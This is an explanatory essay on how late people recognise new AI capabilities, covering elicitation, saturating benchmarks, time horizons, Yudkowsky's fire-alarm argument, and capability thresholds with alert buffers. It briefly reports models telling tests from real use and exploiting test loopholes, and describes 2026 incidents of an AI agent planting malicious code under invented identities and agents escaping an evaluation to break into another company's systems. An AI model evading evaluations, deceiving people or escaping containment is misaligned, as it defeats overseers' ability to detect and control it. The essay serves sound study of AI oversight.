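# Recognising emerging AI capabilities in time to change course

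## What the timing problem is

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) base their decisions on what they believe AI systems can do. These beliefs tend to lag behind what the systems can actually do, and some decisions help only if made early. The timing problem is whether these people can learn of a new ability soon enough to decide differently.

A small case has most of the features of the timing problem. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested a language model that OpenAI was already selling. Without retraining it, they added one sentence, "Let's think step by step", before its answers. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model had solved 17.7% without the sentence and solved 78.7% with it. On GSM8K, another such set, its score went up from 10.4% to 40.7%. Anyone who had judged the model by the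 lower scores, whether because they were worried about it or were thinking of buying it, had underestimated what it could already do.

### Five steps from a capability to a changed decision

A capability is something an AI system can do when used well, even if no one has seen it do so yet. Five steps lead from a capability to a changed decision: the model gains the ability, someone gets the model to use it, a test detects it, people with authority believe the result, and a decision takes effect.

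The starting point is hard to date. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that abilities change through new tools, memory and surrounding software as well as through better models. A system that failed a test in March may therefore pass it in June with the same underlying model. A system that is weak at an easy task can also be strong at a hard one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of current systems "jagged", with leading models answering expert science questions but still miscounting the objects in a picture.

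Elicitation is the work of bringing out the best a model can do in a test, using prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and computing time. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, published guidelines that separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A spurious failure has an easy fix and has little to do with the model's ability. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an answer without checking it despite having time left. A real failure has no obvious fix, and nobody can be sure whether more effort would remove it. An evaluator who stops too soon will record a spurious failure as an inability. METR offered these categories as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using the method.

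An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. It covers only the tasks and conditions that its designers thought to include. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore concludes that the worst behaviour found in safety tests is only a lower bound on the worst harm the model could do. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

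Tests also saturate, which means the best models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual cycle, in which models soon master a new test, someone writes a harder one, and nobody can compare scores on the two. The time horizon is an attempt to put very different tasks on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than the person would. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon on them can't be assumed to hold for nursing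 or negotiation. Even this scale is running short of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called its enlarged task set "now nearly saturated".

A test result changes nothing until people with authority believe it. They may never receive it, they may doubt the method, or money or pride may give them a reason to wait for a better result. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) gives the example of the French Academy of Sciences, which in the late 18th century denied that stones fall from the sky until the evidence became overwhelming.

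Developers try to shorten this stage by agreeing in advance what result will count. A capability threshold is a predefined level of ability at which a developer or a law requires new safeguards. An alert threshold is a lower level that models should reach first, leaving time to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the leading laboratories' safety frameworks as requiring stricter measures when a model has specific dangerous capabilities, whether or not it has gone on sale. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Thresholds don't help when a test misses an ability.

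The last step ends only when the decision changes something in the world. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which covers AI in robots and other machines, counts the delay as lasting until an institution has a response that can deal with the consequences, so public statements and preliminary consultations do not end it. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a human reviewer's sign-off on an AI system's actions is largely a formality unless the reviewer has good enough evidence to judge by, enough time to study it, and both the right and the practical means to stop or alter what happens.

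Failures can occur in detection, when nobody draws the ability out or no test catches it, or in action, when people know but do too little or act too late. Disbelief lies somewhere between the two. A GW Regulatory Studies Center commentary illustrates failed detection with the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that brought a tenth of the early internet to a halt in under 24 hours. No agency was watching for one because nobody had thought it plausible. For failed action, the commentary uses the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Both powers understood what the bomb was, but the Soviet Union rejected the conditions and had its own bomb by 1949. COVID-19 involved both kinds of failure, since governments were unsure how the virus spread and also hesitated to act on warnings they already had. These analogies were chosen to make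 a point and don't show how often either failure occurs. They do show that the right remedy depends on the kind of failure, since better tests would not have helped the Baruch Plan.

### The condition for acting in time

Three lengths of time decide whether a response arrives early enough.

- The recognition lag runs from the moment a system has a capability to the moment a given observer accepts that it does. (Economists use the same phrase for the time a government or central bank takes to notice a shock.)
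- The response time runs from recognition to the moment a changed decision takes effect.
- The window runs from the moment the capability exists to the moment after which a changed decision no longer helps.

An observer can act in time if

*recognition lag + response time < window.*

Different observers face different lags, and the length of the window depends on the decision. The window for deciding whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) closes on the day of publication, because anyone can then copy the weights and nobody can recall the copies. The window for deciding whether to retrain a workforce may stay open for years.

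Forecasts affect the condition by changing the recognition lag. The lead time of a correct warning is the time between the warning and the capability's appearance. If a ministry receives a correct warning with a lead time of six months and believes it at once, its recognition lag is minus six months, and a response that takes five months is complete a month before the capability exists. A correct forecast does not change the ministry's lag if the ministry does not believe it.

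In this illustration, which uses assumed numbers, the best model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and the horizon at the frontier (the most capable models at a given date, and the companies that build them) doubles every four months. A government takes three months to accept that models have reached a 16-hour horizon, and five more to bring a rule into force. The horizon doubles twice in those eight months, so it is 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 hours when the rule takes effect. In general, a horizon that starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months.

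| Assumed doubling time | Horizon at recognition (month 3) | Horizon when the rule takes effect (month 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32 hours | about 102 hours |
| 4 months | about 27 hours | 64 hours |
| 7 months | about 22 hours | about 35 hours |

Whether 64 hours is too late depends on the rule. Suppose its safeguards work only against models with horizons below 40 hours. If the frontier horizon doubles every four months, it passes 40 hours after about 5.3 months, so the government's total delay of eight months is longer than the window. If the government had recognised the capability on the first day, its five-month response would only just have fitted. A rule designed to work up to 100 hours would have had a window of more than ten months, long enough even with the eight-month delay. There are therefore at least three ways to satisfy the condition: recognising the capability sooner,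 responding faster, or designing the rule for the models that will exist when it comes into force.

The assumptions are open to dispute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so nobody could yet confirm a horizon of 64 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to using the scale as a guide to real work. By his reading of company data, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. These figures use a stricter success rate and messier tasks than the table, so they can't be compared with it directly. He also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's own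 tasks is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend would predict, and slower growth would leave more time.

The same inequality appears in a narrower setting in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a pause in AI development agreed between two rival countries. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work, the leader needs time to find out (*D*) and time to restart its own programme (*ℓ*). Unless the pause is due to end sooner anyway, the leader stays ahead only if *D* + *ℓ* is shorter than the time its rival needs to catch up. In Gan's example, that catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two, because both countries keep accumulating computing power while their models do not improve. An inspection system that finds every breach within a year would suit the first day of the pause, but if a breach began at month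 12 and took ten months to find, the rival would already have overtaken the leader.

Gan presents the figures as a scenario and assumes that the damage comes from being overtaken. In the same example, a leader that paused for the full 36 months would lose its lead for a while but still reach the final milestone first. The general lesson is that a window can shrink while every visible measure of capability stays the same.

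A lag does not always do harm. Sienicki and Sienicki note that existing restrictions may already cover a new ability, and that a developer can postpone deployment until an adequate response is ready. Postponing deployment allows more time to respond but does not shorten the lag.

### Who observes and who decides

The recognition lag depends on the observer, so one capability can have several lags at once. A developer's staff are the first to see an internal model, which the company has trained and uses but has not released. Outside evaluators see what the developer lets them see, and governments and the public mostly see what gets published. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a recent example. METR worked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to results from unreleased models, and published its findings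 on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Readers of the report learned METR's conclusion but could not see much of the evidence for it.

Investors track AI capabilities too. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street studying METR's chart of time horizons for signs that progress is speeding up or tapering off. Meanwhile, companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the line keeps rising. They spend this money before the capabilities it is meant to pay for exist, so these investors are betting on a negative recognition lag, in which capabilities are recognised before they emerge.

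Developers choose whether to train a larger model, release it, pause, guard it against theft or invest in more computing power. Governments choose whether to regulate, fund, buy or negotiate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that these choices call for different evidence. Security policy should respond to the first demonstration of a dangerous ability, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building test facilities too early. Policy on jobs and training can wait for measurable effects on wages and employment, on the assumption that such disruption takes years.

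People also miss out on benefits when they recognise a capability late. A firm that tried OpenAI's model on arithmetic early in 2022, saw it fail four problems in five and dropped the idea missed an ability that adding one sentence to the prompt would have brought out. The same condition applies to decisions to use or invest in an ability that others have overlooked, but the time limit is different. An investor's advantage lasts until competitors notice the ability too. A clinic that could have used a tool but didn't loses the benefit month by month, and there may be no final deadline for adopting it.

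The condition covers only lateness. A timely decision can still be a bad one, and wanting to act early makes that more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

People hold four competing views about how to respond to the timing problem. Some think recognition will come too late, so preparations have to begin without it. Others think well-designed tests and thresholds can give warning in time. A third group expects AI's effects to arrive slowly enough for governments to wait for evidence, and a fourth wants developers to slow down so that understanding can catch up. They disagree on five questions of fact: whether anyone can foresee a new capability, how much tests miss in an existing model, how long measurement takes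 to register a change, how long developers' knowledge takes to reach outsiders, and whether recognition changes what people decide.

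## The view that recognition will come too late

People who hold this view expect that no sign of dangerous AI will convince everyone concerned while there is still time to respond. They conclude that developers and governments have to decide in advance what they will do, and base that decision on evidence that a reasonable sceptic can still dispute. The best-known case for the view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

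Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. He was answering researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do) was too distant for useful safety work. In effect, they proposed to wait until AGI was closer, but they had not said how they would recognise that point. He used a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien fleet due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. Anyone who preferred to wait would have to give the others a timetable of what to start and when.

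### The smoke-filled room

The argument relies on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, some alone and some with two other people. After a few minutes the experimenters let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

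Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care, only 10% did. When three unsuspecting students sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three groups out of eight, although by Yudkowsky's account it grew dense enough to make them cough. If each of these students had decided independently and been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38%, though eight groups is a small sample.

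Yudkowsky's explanation is "pluralistic ignorance": each person tries to look calm while glancing at the others, and takes their calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false, yet he thinks people find it much easier to leave when one rings. The alarm is common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard it and knows that the others have too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. If he is right, a profession or a government can fail to act even when it is full of people who privately accept that a capability exists, because each is unsure what the others think.

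*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results covering more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others made people less likely to help in an emergency. The effect was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. It was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when the bystanders were ordinary participants rather than actors told to stay passive, and when they were not strangers. Many AI researchers know one another, so an experiment on strangers may overstate how much the presence of others will discourage them from acting.

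The effect is better established than the explanation that people fear looking foolish. In *Beyond fire alarms*, which goes back to the original papers, Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, notes that Darley and Latané had already run a study in which participants overheard someone having a seizure. Those who believed that others could hear it too were slower to help, even though nobody could see what they did. Fear of looking foolish can't easily explain that. In the smoke study, those who stayed in the room told the experimenters they had taken the smoke for steam or smog, and two suggested a "truth gas". If they were being honest, the presence of others had changed what they believed as well as what they dared to do.

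Grace also doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed put even though a smoke alarm was sounding. The psychologist never wrote up the rerun, so it is little more than an anecdote. In 1979, ten people died in the restaurant of a burning Woolworths store in Manchester, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and the alarms.

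Grace thinks that people who leave a school or dormitory when a fire alarm sounds are mostly obeying a rule that an authority made long before. An official can write that rule without looking frightened, because there is no fire at the time. Alarms also wake people who are asleep. On this account, a fire alarm is a social arrangement that people create, so the lack of a natural one for AI doesn't show that nobody could create one.

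### Experts close to a breakthrough

Yudkowsky next claims that even the people making a breakthrough often can't tell how near it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first self-sustaining one.

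Yudkowsky thinks that experts judge how far off an advance is by how hard the task feels with their current tools, and a problem can feel just as hard two years before it is solved as fifty years before. But the tools keep improving. He estimates that one computer science graduate can do in a week what the whole research community could barely do with neural networks about five years earlier, a figure that comes from replies he got on Twitter and matched his own impression. Researchers at the forefront don't feel this improvement, because their employers always pay them to do whatever is still difficult. Outsiders are in an even worse position, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while outsiders judge by what they know themselves.

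A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares breakthroughs to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected number of rolls still to come is 20 before every roll, including the last. A perfectly rational forecaster therefore gives the same answer throughout and is badly wrong at the end. If breakthroughs arrive like this, not even an expert can give a useful warning.

It is not clear that Wright and Fermi support this view, since they are two striking cases chosen to make the point, and Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. If how difficult a technology seems is no guide to how far off it is, then seeming difficulty is also no evidence that AGI is close. Rolls of a die are independent of one another, whereas the time horizon of AI models has followed a measurable trend for several years. The Wright brothers' contemporaries had no such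 measure.

His evidence about AI researchers is partly anecdotal. At a conference where well-known researchers had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Scores on these were then between 50% and 60%, and the researcher was confident they would not reach 80% or 90%. Within a few months, a paper reported results of up to 70%, still below the range the researcher had given.

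Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that within 121 years machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A random subset was asked about every *task* instead, and their combined forecast was 44 years. He concludes that the respondents had no real estimate to report. Comments under his essay suggest that earlier questions affected the answers. The respondents who gave the later date had first put dates on four particular occupations, then on one they expected to be especially hard to automate, so they had reason to place "all occupations" later still. But an estimate that can change by 77 years with the wording and order of the questions is no basis for deciding when to start preparing.

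### How sceptics can explain away each result

Yudkowsky accepts that there may be warning signs, the equivalent of smoke under the door, but he argues that people will always be able to dispute what they mean. Before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, some people thought that a machine would need progress towards general intelligence to do it. They mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky sees this as a selection effect and argues that the first impressive tasks machines master will be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

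A result is evidence that AGI is near only if it is more likely in a world where AGI is near than in one where AGI is far off. A sceptic can reply that the result came from a shortcut and so was about equally likely in both. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, was more significant than Deep Blue because its methods were more general. He couldn't prove it, and anyone who disagreed could dismiss AlphaGo's success as evidence that AGI was near, as people had rightly dismissed Deep Blue's success at chess.

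*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* adds other feats that people once proposed as signs, including passing a Turing test (in which a judge tries to tell a machine's conversation from a person's), creating art and driving cars. AI systems have since achieved them without any wide agreement that AGI was imminent. The criteria that leading researchers have offered are little better, because AGI would more or less have arrived by the time any of them was met. As Yudkowsky summarises these criteria, the researchers will believe AGI is close when they can see how to build it, when their own work stops feeling difficult, or when a machine seems impressively clever in ways that still feel like magic to them.

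Grace is agnostic about whether a clear signal will come, and she thinks people can manage without one. In her experience, when people smell burning, one asks whether anyone else can smell it, another goes to look, and their concern grows or fades as they share what they notice. She finds the same pattern on a larger scale. Worry about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, spread from a few people and led to the Asilomar conference, though some scientists remained opposed throughout. A small group was investigating damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, and national bans on CFCs, the gases responsible, seem to have followed. Even a signal as clear as Hiroshima had not brought Japan's surrender by the time the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

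A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* accepts that most risks come without an alarm but thinks this is bad news, because people then have no way to establish that everyone agrees. In the ozone and DNA cases, concern built up without an alarm, but that doesn't mean it will build up fast enough for AI. Grace suspects, in a footnote, that people will act together on AI too late. Her disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore smaller than it first appears. Both expect society to be slow, but they differ over whether conversation and accumulating evidence can speed it up.

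### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if everyone agreed that a capability existed, they would still need to know what it would do once people were using it, and they tend to learn that late as well. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this problem the "dilemma of control". Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

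*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a technology is so hard to control once it is in use. People and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and their experience with it reveals its risks. The same experience also creates groups with an interest in keeping it. A hospital that reorganises its records around an AI system, for instance, will learn the system's faults by using it, but by then it will have retrained its staff and signed the contracts. Waiting for better evidence therefore delays control and also makes it harder.

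The dilemma describes a tendency, and Grace's examples include exceptions to both halves. Biologists took the dangers of recombinant DNA seriously while the research was still new. Governments restricted CFCs after manufacturers had built them into ordinary products.

An early consensus can also fail. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that scientists had long debated the ethics of editing human genes in ways that children would inherit, and had agreed that it was too soon to try. No binding rule enforced their agreement. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and China made the practice a crime only afterwards. People who agree in advance on how to respond to an AI capability therefore also need to decide who will enforce the agreement.

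Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can easily reverse or correct once they know more, rather than relying on better prediction. A government department, for example, might buy an AI service on a one-year contract and keep the staff who could do the work without it. Such choices leave more time to change course, so people who are slow to recognise a capability have a better chance of acting in time. They also limit the damage from excessive caution, provided that restrictions are as easy to lift as to impose. In his case studies, Collingridge traces the inflexibility of mature technologies to entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale. The AI industry already has rival companies and enormous data centres, so keeping decisions reversible will probably get harder as the industry grows.

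### The cost of preparing too early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asks when an hour of work on a distant danger does the most good. The further away the danger is, the less anyone knows about the form it will take, so early work is more likely to aim at the wrong target. Ord calls this nearsightedness, and it is a reason to wait. But some kinds of work are worth more when done early. A field is easier to steer before people have invested heavily in one direction, skills learned early stay useful for longer, and early recruits can recruit others. Ord advises concentrating on these kinds of work while the danger is distant and leaving most of the narrowly targeted work until it is closer.

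Yudkowsky's essay includes an example of how early research can assume a different kind of AI system from the one developers later build. In 2017, one problem he thought worth working on was how to make a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and reward, pursue a goal defined by things in the world instead of by its reward signal. The leading AI systems of 2026 grew out of language models, which developers train first to predict text. Developers now use reinforcement learning on these models too, so work on the 2017 problem may still be useful.

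Ord's advice is hard to follow without knowing roughly how far off the danger is, and Yudkowsky denies that anyone knows. Someone who thinks AGI could be five years away or fifty can't say when to stop recruiting and start on the specific problem. A reasonable course is to do some of both. This would fit with Yudkowsky's suggestion that people who intend to start "later" spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best safety plan they can, and publish it even if it embarrasses them. The plan will probably be wrong, but replacing it would take only another couple of hours.

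### The claim in 2026

Yudkowsky predicted that, short of a running AGI, no sign would let people act without worrying about looking foolish. In 2026 many researchers and company heads did voice alarm in public, including in a letter and an essay that called for a slower pace, though there was no single event that everyone had accepted as the signal.

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), an opinion piece by a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2021 to 2025), describes two incidents that might have served as a warning. In one, an AI agent from Anthropic tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using invented identities to trick a person into running it. In the other, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they took more than 17,000 actions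 before the company contained them. OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible. The former CISA head complains that such incidents are easy to dismiss because they did no serious harm.

Yudkowsky's narrow claim has held up, since there were plenty of warning signs and people kept arguing about them. His claim that embarrassment keeps experts quiet has held up less well. Expressing alarm gradually became respectable, much as Grace expected, and distinguished people now worry about AI in public. Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this, writing that more respected figures might come to share his concern and that signs might become blatant shortly before the end. That makes his argument hard to refute, because both silence and rising alarm are compatible with it.

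The alarm of 2026 doesn't show that recognition came in time, either. Whether it did depends on when it becomes too late to change course, which nobody knows, and on whether worried people make different decisions. Company heads have a commercial reason to describe their products as powerful, so a doubter can explain away their warnings too.

The former CISA head wants the US government to set up a council of technical leaders from AI companies and senior security officials, which would meet every week to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. Members would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what to do if it were true. Their report would go to one White House official with the authority to order more tests or convene an emergency response. The proposal resembles Grace's idea of an alarm, because the authority to act would be in place before anyone needed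 it. Grace advises anyone who thinks alarms are important to choose measurable benchmarks before social pressure sets in, and to get authoritative agreement on what precautions to take when a model reaches them.

False alarms would be a problem. If each weekly report had, say, a 5% chance of raising a serious false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Grace remembers leaving an Oxford dormitory for fire alarms so many times in quick succession that by the last time she was fairly unconcerned about fire.

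## The view that tests and thresholds can give warning in time

Two years after Grace advised people to choose benchmarks early, AI companies began trying something similar. Supporters of this approach want developers to name dangerous capabilities beforehand, test for them regularly, and commit to acting when a test is positive. They think tests can show that a capability is close while developers still have time to add safeguards, though they don't claim to know when it will arrive.

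### Naming the danger beforehand

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of this view, written by a team that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Models pick up abilities in training that their developers neither wanted nor foresaw, so the team argued that developers have to look for them. They listed nine, including cyber attack, deception, acquiring weapons and building other AI systems. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, assuming that someone misused it or that it acted against its developer's intentions. A developer who follows this rule takes precautions because of what a model can do, before it has done any damage.

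Shevlane and colleagues proposed that before training a new model, a developer test its earlier and smaller models to predict what the new one could do. The developer would then test the new model at intervals during training. Worrying results would be grounds for delaying or pausing the training. If the model passed, the developer would release it in stages and keep testing. They also advised developers not to promise customers or investors a model by a fixed date, and to have other work ready for the computers that a paused training run would leave idle. Both measures make stopping easier, which should shorten the response time.

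In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, gave the approach its usual form. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even developing the model until they are. He calls X a tripwire, and his main example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests this might mean that someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, would have a better than 10% chance of success. A developer whose model can do this may release it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer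 that can't meet both conditions should not even keep the model.

People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can both accept such a commitment. Someone who thinks it is imminent expects the commitment to bring safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects the commitment to require little more than testing for now. The commitment also partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that sceptics can explain away every result, because sceptics who accept it have agreed beforehand which result will count. They can still dispute whether the test measured the right thing.

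A tripwire also gives staff something to plan for. Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next set of safeguards in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, a promise it dropped in February 2026.

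Karnofsky acknowledged the approach's weaknesses. Companies had published the first such policies only in late 2023, and he warned that the commitments might not be good enough to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrived within a few years. He did not expect companies to give up large commercial opportunities to keep voluntary promises, so he wanted regulation to follow. Until then, a company could include an escape clause that released it from its promise if a rival without similar commitments was close to building a more capable model. He also thought the method suited preventable disasters better than harm that builds up through many small incidents.

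Karnofsky (2024) answered the charge of immaturity later that year in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He recommends developing safety practices the way companies develop AI products, by releasing them early and improving them, and thinks this may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. The comparison with products is limited, because a company learns within days that customers dislike a new feature but may not find out that a tripwire was in the wrong place until a model has passed it.

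### Why a test can rule a danger out but not in

In the most informative test for Karnofsky's tripwire, researchers would give novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without a model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, but these are expensive and slow. So in 2024 most evaluators asked the model questions about chemistry or biology, though answering these is much easier than guiding a person through the work.

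An easy test is useful as long as models fail it. A model that answers biology questions badly is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. If it answers them well, the developer has learned only that this test no longer rules the danger out. It may then need months of laboratory work to find out whether the danger is real, and the models will go on improving in the meantime. For this reason Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. (Hidden abilities, which a test misses altogether, are a separate problem.)

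Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds such a buffer into the procedure. The company calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and runs "early warning evaluations" to check how close a model is to them. It sets each alert threshold to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold.

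### How far below the danger to set the alert

Suppose a developer tests its best model every *I* months and needs *R* months to prepare safeguards, while the ability in question doubles every *D* months. In the worst case, the model scores just under the alert threshold on the day of a test. The ability then grows for *I* months before the next test sets off the alert, and for another *R* months while the developer prepares. In that time it doubles (*I* + *R*)/*D* times. The alert threshold therefore has to be lower than the capability threshold by a factor of

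2^((*I* + *R*)/*D*).

If tests run every three months, preparation takes three months and the time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon can grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, over those six months. If the danger begins at a time horizon of 40 hours (an assumed figure), the alert threshold has to be about 14 hours. If the horizon doubles every two months, the factor is 2³, or 8, and the threshold has to be five hours.

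| Months between tests | Months to prepare | Factor if ability doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 22.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |

The factor is very sensitive to the doubling time, which the developer has to estimate. Suppose the developer expects four months and sets the alert at 14 hours, but progress has sped up and the doubling time is now two months. A model that scores just under 14 hours in January will have reached 40 hours, where the danger begins, by the April test. That test triggers the alert, but the safeguards arrive three months late, in July, when the horizon is about 113 hours, even though the developer has followed its policy exactly. Setting the alert at five hours would have prevented this, as would cutting the combined time for testing and preparation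 from six months to three, which would bring the necessary factor back to 2.8.

A very low alert threshold brings back the problem of false alarms, since it goes off while the danger is still far off. The formula also assumes smooth growth. Shevlane and colleagues note that some abilities appear only when models reach a certain size, and a buffer calculated from past doublings does not protect against a sudden jump. The calculated factor is therefore best treated as a minimum.

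Companies' actual margins have been hard to determine. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares the leading companies' rules on when to test. The rules were based on "effective compute", the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for improvements such as better algorithms. OpenAI was to run new tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Anthropic's early policy also required a sixfold buffer. If a company has a sixfold buffer and tests at every fourfold increase, effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of 1.5 in which to prepare the safeguards.

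Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, according to the history of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. In the same revision, it began allowing improvements made after initial training to accumulate for six months, rather than three, before a full assessment. It had found that testing every three months pushed staff to test often rather than thoroughly. This is a reasonable defence, because a rushed test that misses an ability gives no warning. By the formula, though, the longer interval raises the necessary factor from 2.8 to 4.8, assuming three months of preparation and a doubling time of four months.

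Setting an alert sensibly requires a forecast, and European rules now call for one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The code also asks them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier reached by any of their existing models. This estimate could supply the missing *D*, and comparing it later with what happened would show whether the developer had noticed an acceleration.

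### Acting before the answer is known

Eventually a model passes the easy tests, and its developer can no longer rule out the danger but has not confirmed it either. Under a precautionary designation, the developer treats the model as if it had the capability and applies the safeguards while it continues to investigate. The main benefit is that the developer can respond before it settles the scientific question. If the model turns out to be harmless, the extra security will have been unnecessary and the model will have refused some legitimate users' requests.

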